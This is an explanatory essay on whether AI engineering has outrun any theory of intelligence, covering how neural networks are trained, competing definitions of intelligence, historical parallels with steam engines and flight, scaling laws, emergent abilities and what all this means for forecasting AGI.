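# Whether AI engineering has outrun the science of intelligence, and what that means for forecasting

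## What is the claim that AI engineering has outrun the science of intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that takes intelligence when people do it. Its leading systems in the 2020s are neural networks, which get their abilities from training on very large amounts of data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Developers have become very good at training these networks, but they still have no agreed theory of what intelligence is and which mechanisms produce it that is good enough to predict what a new system will be able to do.

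Many of the people who point out this gap build or study AI systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, calls it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about closing the gap, but they write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that engineers found today's training methods mostly by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Every leading AI company now has a team working out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Few insiders dispute the gap, but they disagree about what it implies, especially for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

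### How a network gets its abilities

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers that encode text, an image or a sound. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, then combines the results and passes them on. The numbers from the last layer encode an answer. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is noise.

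Simon and colleagues list what a developer has to supply: an architecture (the layout of the chain), a dataset, an objective that scores how wrong the output is, and a rule for changing the weights. For a language model the data is text, and the objective usually measures how badly the network predicted the next word or word fragment. The basic rule fits on one line:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

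Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the error, and η for a small step size. For each weight, the gradient ∇L measures how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. With a step size of 0.001, a weight of 0.500 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.498. The computer adjusts every weight at once in this way and repeats the process with the next batch of data, so nobody chooses the values by hand.

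This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In the next stage, post-training, developers may show the model worked examples from a field they care about, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that runs, and penalises others. Post-training has a different objective, but it still adjusts the model's weights automatically.

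The developer therefore writes the training procedure, which produces the behaviour. Amodei contrasts this with a food-delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a language model summarises a financial document, it isn't running a function that someone wrote for the task, and nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers still control a good deal, as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg making the same point about a tomato plant, which you can water and weed around without any idea how it works.

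### Three things one might fail to understand

"Nobody understands AI" is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody knows what intelligence is in general, why training works, or what a particular trained model is doing. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a misunderstanding that can result. An engineer hears that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, takes this to mean that nobody understands the process of growing one, and is indignant because they work on that process every day. The engineer can understand that process even if nobody understands what goes on inside the AI.

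Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant, which is about as complete as understanding of a machine gets. But understanding this one machine did not give them a theory of intelligence, or explain why training a neural network works, because they had designed the program's parts instead of growing them.

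Knowledge of trained models is patchier. Anthropic's researchers have traced what happens inside one of their models when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal pattern that stands for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. This finding covers one model and doesn't explain why training produced a two-step route when a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would also have answered the question. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such circuits, of which researchers have found a small number.

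Knowing why training works is a separate matter, and mathematicians do know in some simple cases. Simon and colleagues count deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, among the settings where simple mathematics fully captures learning. But a stack of such layers is equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix, so a person could master the theory of how these networks learn without learning anything about intelligence. Real networks include nonlinear steps, and they perform better on new data than classical learning theory can guarantee or explain. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory that would describe coarse averages over a network, as the physics of gases describes pressure without following each molecule. They leave the inner workings of particular models to a neighbouring field, mechanistic interpretability.

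An error from 2024 illustrates the same separation. Language models of the time, when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, tended to answer 9.11. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined a small Llama model whose weights anyone can download. The weights and the training rule did not explain the mistake, so they had to record which parts of the model became active on the question. Some of the most active parts were linked to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

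Nobody has a full theory of intelligence in general, so the example here is a candidate, global workspace theory. It holds that specialised parts of the brain compete to place information in a small shared store, which all the other parts can read. It is a theory of consciousness, but it gives that store a central role in high-level thinking. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who helped to work out how neurons might implement it, calls it "barely a theory" in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. In 2021 Google DeepMind released Perceiver, a network that fuses text, images and audio, and which nobody had deliberately designed as a workspace. Ryota Kanai and two co-workers had to run a series of experiments to discover that it had the hallmarks of one. Even if the theory is right, they could use it only to decide what to look for, and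 they needed the experiments to learn whether Perceiver had it.

Keeping these apart also helps in judging Amodei's word "unprecedented". Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and that trial-and-error aircraft helped to motivate aerodynamics. These examples seem to contradict Amodei, but the builders of steam engines lacked only the general theory and could say what each valve was for. A commenter in the forum discussion *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* offers a closer match, grouping trained models with plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs as artefacts whose makers, unlike those of bridges and planes, often cannot readily explain their behaviour. Amodei's word is probably too strong, though no cultivar or drug has anything like a language model's range of abilities.

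### AGI, compute and timelines

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how AGI is defined, and published definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind grades systems in five levels by performance and generality (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). A system that did most paid work well but could not master an unfamiliar science might meet OpenAI's definition and fail a stricter one. Two forecasters can therefore name dates ten years apart even if they disagree only about what counts as AGI.

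Many forecasts also lean on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The quantities are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, gives these estimates:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 |
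| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | 1.3 |

The GPT-4 figure is easy to check roughly. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at full speed the run would have used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At a third of full speed, the total is 2 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch's number. By December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 runs of that size every month, according to Lee's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025).

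Some of these estimates are rough. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers the compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Error alone could therefore explain a gap as small as the one between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, but it is less likely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Five is the best single estimate, and the interval is the range of growth rates that remain plausible given the data. Because growth compounds, the range of possible totals widens over time. Over three years, fivefold growth multiplies compute by 125, while fourfold growth multiplies it by 64 and sixfold growth by 216.

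In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2080. The median is 2038, which means the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, not that they expect it in 2038. The years 2029 to 2080 form an 80% interval, with a 10% probability on either side. The interval extends further after the median than before it because AGI could take a very long time but cannot arrive in the past.

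A forecaster's median date for AGI and the interval around it can change separately. Evidence that AGI is harder than people had supposed moves the median later. Evidence that the forecaster's whole picture is unreliable widens the interval but may leave the median unchanged, and it can even raise the chance of a very early date. Many public statements don't include enough information to identify a median or an interval. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, but the article attaches no probability to those years.

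### What people conclude from the gap

Some conclude that nobody can build AGI without a theory of intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch argued this in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He accepts that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain. But he argues that people are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations, and that a programmer who can't explain this ability can't guess what functions the program must have. He concludes that philosophical progress has to come first. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that someone must specify the ability before a machine can have it, since training is meant to produce abilities that nobody specified. People disagree about whether training has produced the ability Deutsch means because they disagree about what intelligence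 is.

Deutsch's argument also supports late dates less than one might expect. The genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are few, so whatever makes the difference in intelligence must be compact. He thinks it plausible that only one idea is missing, and that idea could come next year.

Another conclusion is that nobody would recognise AGI if it came. Deutsch also holds a version of this view, arguing in The Decoder's *True general intelligence starts with having your own story* that one cannot test for AGI the way one tests software. Events in September 2026 gave the worry some support. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. The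 ARC Prize team, which had run one of the most striking tests of the model, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

But much of that confusion comes from loose definitions, not only from the lack of a theory. Two people who agree beforehand on a list of tasks and a pass mark can settle whether a system passes without knowing how it works. They may still disagree about whether the list captures intelligence, and a theory would help with that.

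The most important conclusion for forecasting is that nobody can say when AGI will come. A reader replying to Davies in *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* argues that someone who thinks AGI only requires bigger language models can plot their growth on a graph and look for the threshold, but if AGI is instead one or more unsolved research problems, the graph does not contain the answer. The difficulty remains even if bigger models are enough, though the commenter does not go that far. A scaling law (a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute) gives the error for each amount of compute, but not the error at which a system becomes able to do nearly all intellectual work. That threshold has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from a theory of intelligence.

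This is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's position, although the same people are often drawn to both. Someone who is sure that AGI needs a theory that doesn't exist yet can predict that AGI won't arrive until the theory is found. Someone who thinks developers might stumble on AGI by training larger networks can't be sure of that, and this uncertainty means they have to take early dates seriously as well as late ones.

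Forecasters can sometimes predict events they can't explain. Insurers priced annuities from tables of past deaths long before medicine could explain most of those deaths. But they had thousands of deaths to work from, and there is no agreed case of AGI yet. Forecasters therefore have to use indirect measures such as compute, test scores and the pace of past research, and judge how those bear on AGI's arrival. Bengio and colleagues, with contributions from more than 100 experts, say only that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

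## Do the builders of AI systems know what intelligence is, and do they need to?

People who say that AI developers don't know what they are building usually have three claims in mind, and they lean on another that they rarely state. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The people who study intelligence have not agreed on a definition of it.
2. No theory says which mechanisms are enough to produce it.
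3. Developers found present AI systems by search and did not design them.
4. Nobody can build a thing without knowing what it is.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, the builders don't know what intelligence is. The conclusion that they will therefore fail to build it also requires premise 4.

Levine writes in *Cargo Cult AI* that no comprehensive theory explains what intelligence is or how it emerges from first principles, which is premise 2 almost word for word. Levine adds that the success of neural networks at modelling human behaviour is an experimental result with no theoretical foundation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for premise 3 in their 2025 book, where a chapter title describes AI systems as "Grown, Not Crafted". Premise 3 covers the training methods as well as the weights, because researchers found most of those methods by trial and error.

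### Three definitions

When two dozen prominent psychologists were asked to define intelligence in 1986, they all gave somewhat different answers, according to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Three later definitions were written with machines in mind, and each is precise enough to apply to an example.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) looks for what existing definitions have in common and settles on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and pays out a dollar if the agent guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

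Legg and Hutter then add up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
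- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets how much each environment counts. Every extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter need a weighting because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. They favour simple ones to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*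 (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute K. Suppose a researcher has found a 40-bit program that describes some environment. To prove that it is the shortest, they would have to rule out about a trillion shorter programs. Some of those never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. The researcher knows that K is at most 40 but may never learn whether it is less. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent on a large random sample of environments, but Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

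The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents, but they have no elegant way to remove the dependence. They also don't know how well a person would score. They allow that people might not score far above some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

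Chollet regards such an absolute scale as a mistake. He argues that human intelligence is broad but still adapted to a small part of all conceivable problems, and that people can only sensibly measure machines against tasks that matter to people. His other complaint is that enough data can make a program skilled at one task without giving it any general ability. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each paired with a good move, and respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With enough recordings it could beat human players, but it would have learned nothing it could use in another game.

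So Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) finds the same idea in schools, where people tend to call children gifted because they learn fast, and not because they are walking encyclopedias. Leaving out the averaging, each task adds roughly this to a system's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

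Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program present in the system before training. Experience is the relevant, new information the system receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing from the untrained system and the simplest program that gets every training example right, taken together. He multiplies the result by the value people place on the task and averages over all the tasks in the chosen range.

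The formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. In practice, Chollet offers a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and basic geometry. Leading models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, which lends some support to the warning in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition.

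Legg and Hutter had already considered adding efficiency to their definition and decided against it. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But their example concerns efficient use of brain tissue, while Chollet cares about efficient use of information. On information the two sides are closer than they seem, because an agent that learns quickly also collects more reward and gets a higher Υ. They disagree about knowledge that developers build in beforehand, which doesn't count against an agent under Legg and Hutter's definition but counts heavily against it under Chollet's.

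*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI but not intelligence in general. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over more than a century by finding which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. A system that scores 100% is an AGI, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

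The selection and the weights are judgement calls. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of sixteen human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as those involving smell and touch. They weighted the ten equally to favour breadth. More than thirty people put their names to the definition, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, so people who disagree about much else can sometimes agree on a definition.

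Years earlier, Legg and Hutter had raised the serious objection that a computer could get a respectable score on this kind of test by running a separate program for each type of question, while being nearly useless at anything else. Psychologists can assume that a person taking an IQ test doesn't work this way. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet the objection by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can keep adding new questions.

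### How the definitions rank two machines

Library and Apprentice are two imaginary machines. Library stores answers to almost any question about facts, texts or school mathematics and finds them instantly, but it can't learn, and it can't solve any problem whose answer it hasn't stored. Apprentice starts out knowing almost nothing and can't read, but it can work out the rule for a new kind of problem from a few examples and remember it.

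Suppose that on the ten-ability test, Library gets full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, retrieval and speed, and zero for the rest, so it scores 50%. Suppose Apprentice gets full marks only for reasoning, working memory and memory storage, so it scores 30%.

Suppose Chollet's measure is applied to two tasks, a history exam and an unfamiliar grid puzzle. Library passes the exam, but it contained the whole solution from the start, so the generalisation difficulty is zero and the exam adds nothing to its score. The puzzle adds nothing either, because Library never solves it. Apprentice fails the exam but solves the puzzle, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.15. If skill and value both count as 1, the puzzle adds 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.15) = 2, and Apprentice's average over the two tasks is 1.

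To illustrate Legg and Hutter's measure, we can pair the exam with one of their own toy environments, which rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. We assume that the toy takes 10 bits to describe and the exam 30, which is unrealistically short for an exam. Library moves at random in the toy and collects half the available reward, then gets everything right in the exam. Its total is 0.5 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 1 × 2⁻³⁰, or about 0.00049. Apprentice soon spots the pattern in the toy and collects three quarters of the reward, but gets nothing in the exam. Its total is 0.75 × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00073. Passing the exam raised Library's total by only about two parts in a million.

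| Definition | Library | Apprentice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 50% | 30% |
| Chollet, two tasks | 0 | 1 |
| Legg and Hutter, two environments | 0.00049 | 0.00073 |

Legg and Hutter's definition agrees with Chollet's here, but a small change to Library would make them disagree. Suppose Library's developers add a giant table that lists the best next action for every short history an agent might meet in the simplest environments. Library still can't learn anything, but it now does very well in the environments that Legg and Hutter's definition weights most heavily, so it would probably overtake Apprentice on that definition. On Chollet's, it would still score nothing for those environments, since the developers did all the work.

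The choice of definition would matter much less if we were only comparing people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so most sensible definitions would rank them in roughly the same order. Chollet gives chess as an example. No one is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have used more general abilities to learn it. The AI pioneer Allen Newell reasoned in 1973 that chess involves planning, search and several kinds of learning, and researchers concluded that a machine would need those abilities too. Deep Blue beat the world champion 24 years later without most of them, and its builders had learned very little about human thought. Without a definition of intelligence, researchers had spent decades using chess as a stand-in for it, and chess turned out to be a bad one.

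Premise 1 is therefore true, although the trouble is that good definitions conflict, and not that nobody can write one down.

Premise 2, that no theory says which mechanisms are enough, is too broad, because Legg and Hutter describe a mechanism, AIXI, that is enough by their definition. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works out the consequences of each possible course of action, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. No agent can have a higher Υ. But AIXI needs the value of K, and even if someone supplied it, the remaining calculation would be far too large to carry out. The premise should therefore be that nobody has a theory of which mechanisms are enough on computers that people can build.

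This repaired premise also weakens the arguments of some people who rely on it. Levine, writing when GPT-4 was the model everyone discussed, concluded that neural networks would probably never reason scientifically without fundamentally new algorithms. Levine's reasons, such as the failure of networks on situations unlike their training data, were observations about the models of the day, and nobody can derive a general limit on neural networks from a theory of intelligence they don't have.

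### Building first and understanding later

The case against premise 4 (that nobody can build what they don't understand) is older than modern neural networks. Chollet quotes Friedberg, who said in 1958 that for machines to translate, do mathematics or practise a profession, people must either reduce these activities to a science so exact that they can tell a machine precisely what to do, or develop a machine that doesn't need to be told. Developers have since built machines of the second kind without reducing these activities to an exact science.

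Some builders of AI systems are uneasy about how poorly they understand their own methods. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's largest conferences, and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had partly worked, since alchemists contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi complained that researchers relied on techniques whose official explanations nobody had properly checked. He described one team whose error rate jumped from under 25% to almost 100% after someone elsewhere changed how the software rounded numbers. Relying on such techniques might be tolerable in a photo-sharing app, he said, but people were now building systems for health care and public debate.

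Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied online that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that understanding is good, but that engineers have almost always built first. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought Rahimi's attitude had already done harm once. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked, because other methods came with mathematical guarantees.

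Rahimi and LeCun were partly arguing about different questions. Rahimi wanted simple experiments and theorems that would explain methods already in use, and he never claimed that the methods couldn't work without them. LeCun's examples are a better answer to premise 4 than to Rahimi. Even there, the steam engine and the aeroplane need a closer look, because their builders knew more than "built first" suggests.

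Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Newcomen let steam into a cylinder and sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but natural philosophers had been measuring air pressure since the 1640s, so the force that moved the piston was already understood. In the 1760s James Watt, who had a partial understanding of heat, carefully measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine consumed. He found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after each cold spray, so he moved the condensing into a separate vessel, which cut fuel use by more than half.

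Watt could improve his engines without Carnot's theory, but he needed it to know how much better an engine could get. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, with temperatures counted from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, that is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Watt's engines converted a few per cent.

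**Flight.** The Wright brothers are the hard case for LeCun. They started with an equation that other people had worked out for the lift of a wing:

lift = k × area × speed² × C

C depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took their values from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The constant k stands for the pressure of moving air, and engineers had long put it at 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour). In 1901 the Wrights' glider produced far less lift than the equation predicted. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel in Dayton, tested about two hundred miniature wings and made their own tables. They also calculated from their glider tests that k was about 0.0033, so the accepted figure overstated lift by half. They used the new numbers to design their successful glider of 1902, and then the wings and propellers of the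 aircraft that flew in December 1903.

When the Wright brothers first flew, they could not have explained why a curved wing lifts. Ludwig Prandtl and others worked out most of the mathematics over the following fifteen years, and Rao, who trained as an aerospace engineer, says in *The Physics of Intelligence* that the physics of flight is still less complete than the engineering. But the Wrights could calculate how a wing would perform before they built it at full size. If a theory only has to predict what a new machine will do, they had a good part of one, and prediction is what a forecaster needs.

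AI developers have some equivalents of the Wrights' tables. Besides scaling laws, Simon and colleagues point to methods for finding good training settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. They also note that developers can record every weight and every step of training, so the obstacle to understanding is complexity rather than hidden machinery. The Wrights' instruments were much cruder, but they measured lift, which the brothers wanted to increase. Scaling laws predict a model's error on text, and how that error relates to intelligence is disputed.

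Evolution produced human intelligence without a builder, and so without even a partial theory of intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever survived and reproduced. Evolution therefore refutes premise 4 if the premise means that intelligence cannot arise unless somebody understands it first.

The fact that evolution produced intelligence tells us less about whether a particular search will succeed. Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. There is also a selection effect. If evolution had failed to produce intelligence on Earth, nobody would be here to observe it, so one success doesn't show that success was likely.

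Chollet stresses that human abilities reach far beyond the conditions in which they evolved. People whose ancestors lived on the savanna can learn the piano, and he thinks this is because evolution has to select for adaptability. But he also argues that a search for high performance on one fixed objective will take any shortcut available, as the search for a chess champion did. Much therefore depends on whether predicting an enormous variety of human text is more like winning at chess or more like surviving in a changing world. Chollet thought in 2019 that the evidence favoured chess, and compared the neural networks of the time to his video-game program with its stored moves. He left open the possibility that later methods might generalise better. Without a theory, people can only settle the question by building such systems and testing them on problems the systems haven't seen.

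### What the argument still supports

Premise 4 is false as it stands, but the history of engines and aircraft supports a weaker version, that builders need some way to tell whether they are getting closer to their goal. Mine owners could compare how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal. The Wrights could measure lift in pounds, and anyone watching could see whether the machine stayed up. AI developers have equally good measures for particular skills, but their measures of intelligence as a whole can rank the same two machines in opposite orders. This sets AI apart from steam and flight more than the lack of a theory of intelligence does, since the builders of steam engines also lacked a theory.

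It also limits what we can conclude from progress on any one measure. As its developers add stored answers to Library, its score on the ten-ability test rises towards 50%, but it makes no progress by Chollet's definition. Treating that rise as progress towards AGI therefore assumes a definition other than Chollet's.

Without a theory of intelligence, AI developers are roughly where Watt was with the steam engine. They can improve their systems through measurement and partial understanding, but they don't know how far the improvement can go. Present methods may stop well short of general intelligence, or they may reach it with more computing power and data, and nobody can rule out either possibility from first principles.

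Premise 3, that developers found their systems by search, is true of the weights and much of the training method, though developers do design the architecture and choose the data and the objective. The premise doesn't help predict whether AGI is near or far, since a search can succeed early or late. Its main practical consequence is that developers have to test a trained system to find out whether it has abilities they didn't design.

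## How much about a trained system can be explained or predicted?

Developers can predict a large language model's average error on text quite accurately before they train it. They are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do, which is what forecasting AGI requires.

### Scaling laws

Developers measure a model's average error on text it didn't see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next fragment, so a probability of 100% gives an error of 0 and 10% gives an error of 2.3.

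A scaling law relates the average of these errors to training compute:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

In the equation L = E + A × C^(−α), L is the average error of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible part, which would remain however much compute the developer used, because text isn't fully predictable. Even a perfect predictor couldn't be sure how "Her sister's name was" continues. The reducible part, A × C^(−α), shrinks as compute increases, and α sets how fast. Researchers fit the constants A and α to models they have already trained.

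With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Suppose the irreducible part, E, is 1.7 and the reducible part is 0.3, for a total of 2.0. The tenfold increase lowers the reducible part to 0.267 and the total to 1.967. The average probability the model gives the correct fragment (a geometric average) rises from about 13.5% to 14.0%. Halving the reducible part would take about a million times the original compute.

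The exponent depends on the formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted a curve without E in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found an exponent of about 0.05. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues included E in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15 if the developer balances model size against the amount of data. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the reducible error. That percentage isn't directly comparable with Kaplan's, which applies to the whole error. Over many orders of magnitude of compute, the curves separate because Kaplan's heads towards zero and Hoffmann's can never fall below E, though Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve had to level off somewhere.

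These laws work well for shorter extrapolations. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

Nobody knows why the error follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of which trace it to structure in the data, but the architecture and the training rule may matter too. No theory can yet reliably calculate the exponent for a realistic network in advance. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used long before Newton explained them. An astronomer who has only Kepler's laws can predict where Mars will be next year, but can't say what would make the laws fail. Similarly, an AI developer who changes the architecture or the data has to fit the curve again, and nobody can calculate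 how far an existing curve will continue.

The formula also does not show whether a rise from 13.5% to 14.0% is trivial or enough to turn a failed exam into a pass.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, and argued that such abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-4 later used. If the abilities that make up AGI arrive like this, a forecaster who watches today's scores may get no warning.

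Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If errors in different digits are independent, the chance of full credit is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power:

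| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, a model could improve steadily from 50% to 70% accuracy on each digit and still seem to have learned almost nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, much of the apparent sudden jump in its performance turned into gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give all or nothing for each question.

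This explains many of the jumps, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to, because people usually need the whole answer to be right. A system that gets each step of a project right 95% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish a 100-step project less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Accuracy per step may improve smoothly, but the system still goes from useless to useful quite abruptly. A forecaster could predict this only by measuring success on single steps from the start and knowing how many steps the project takes.

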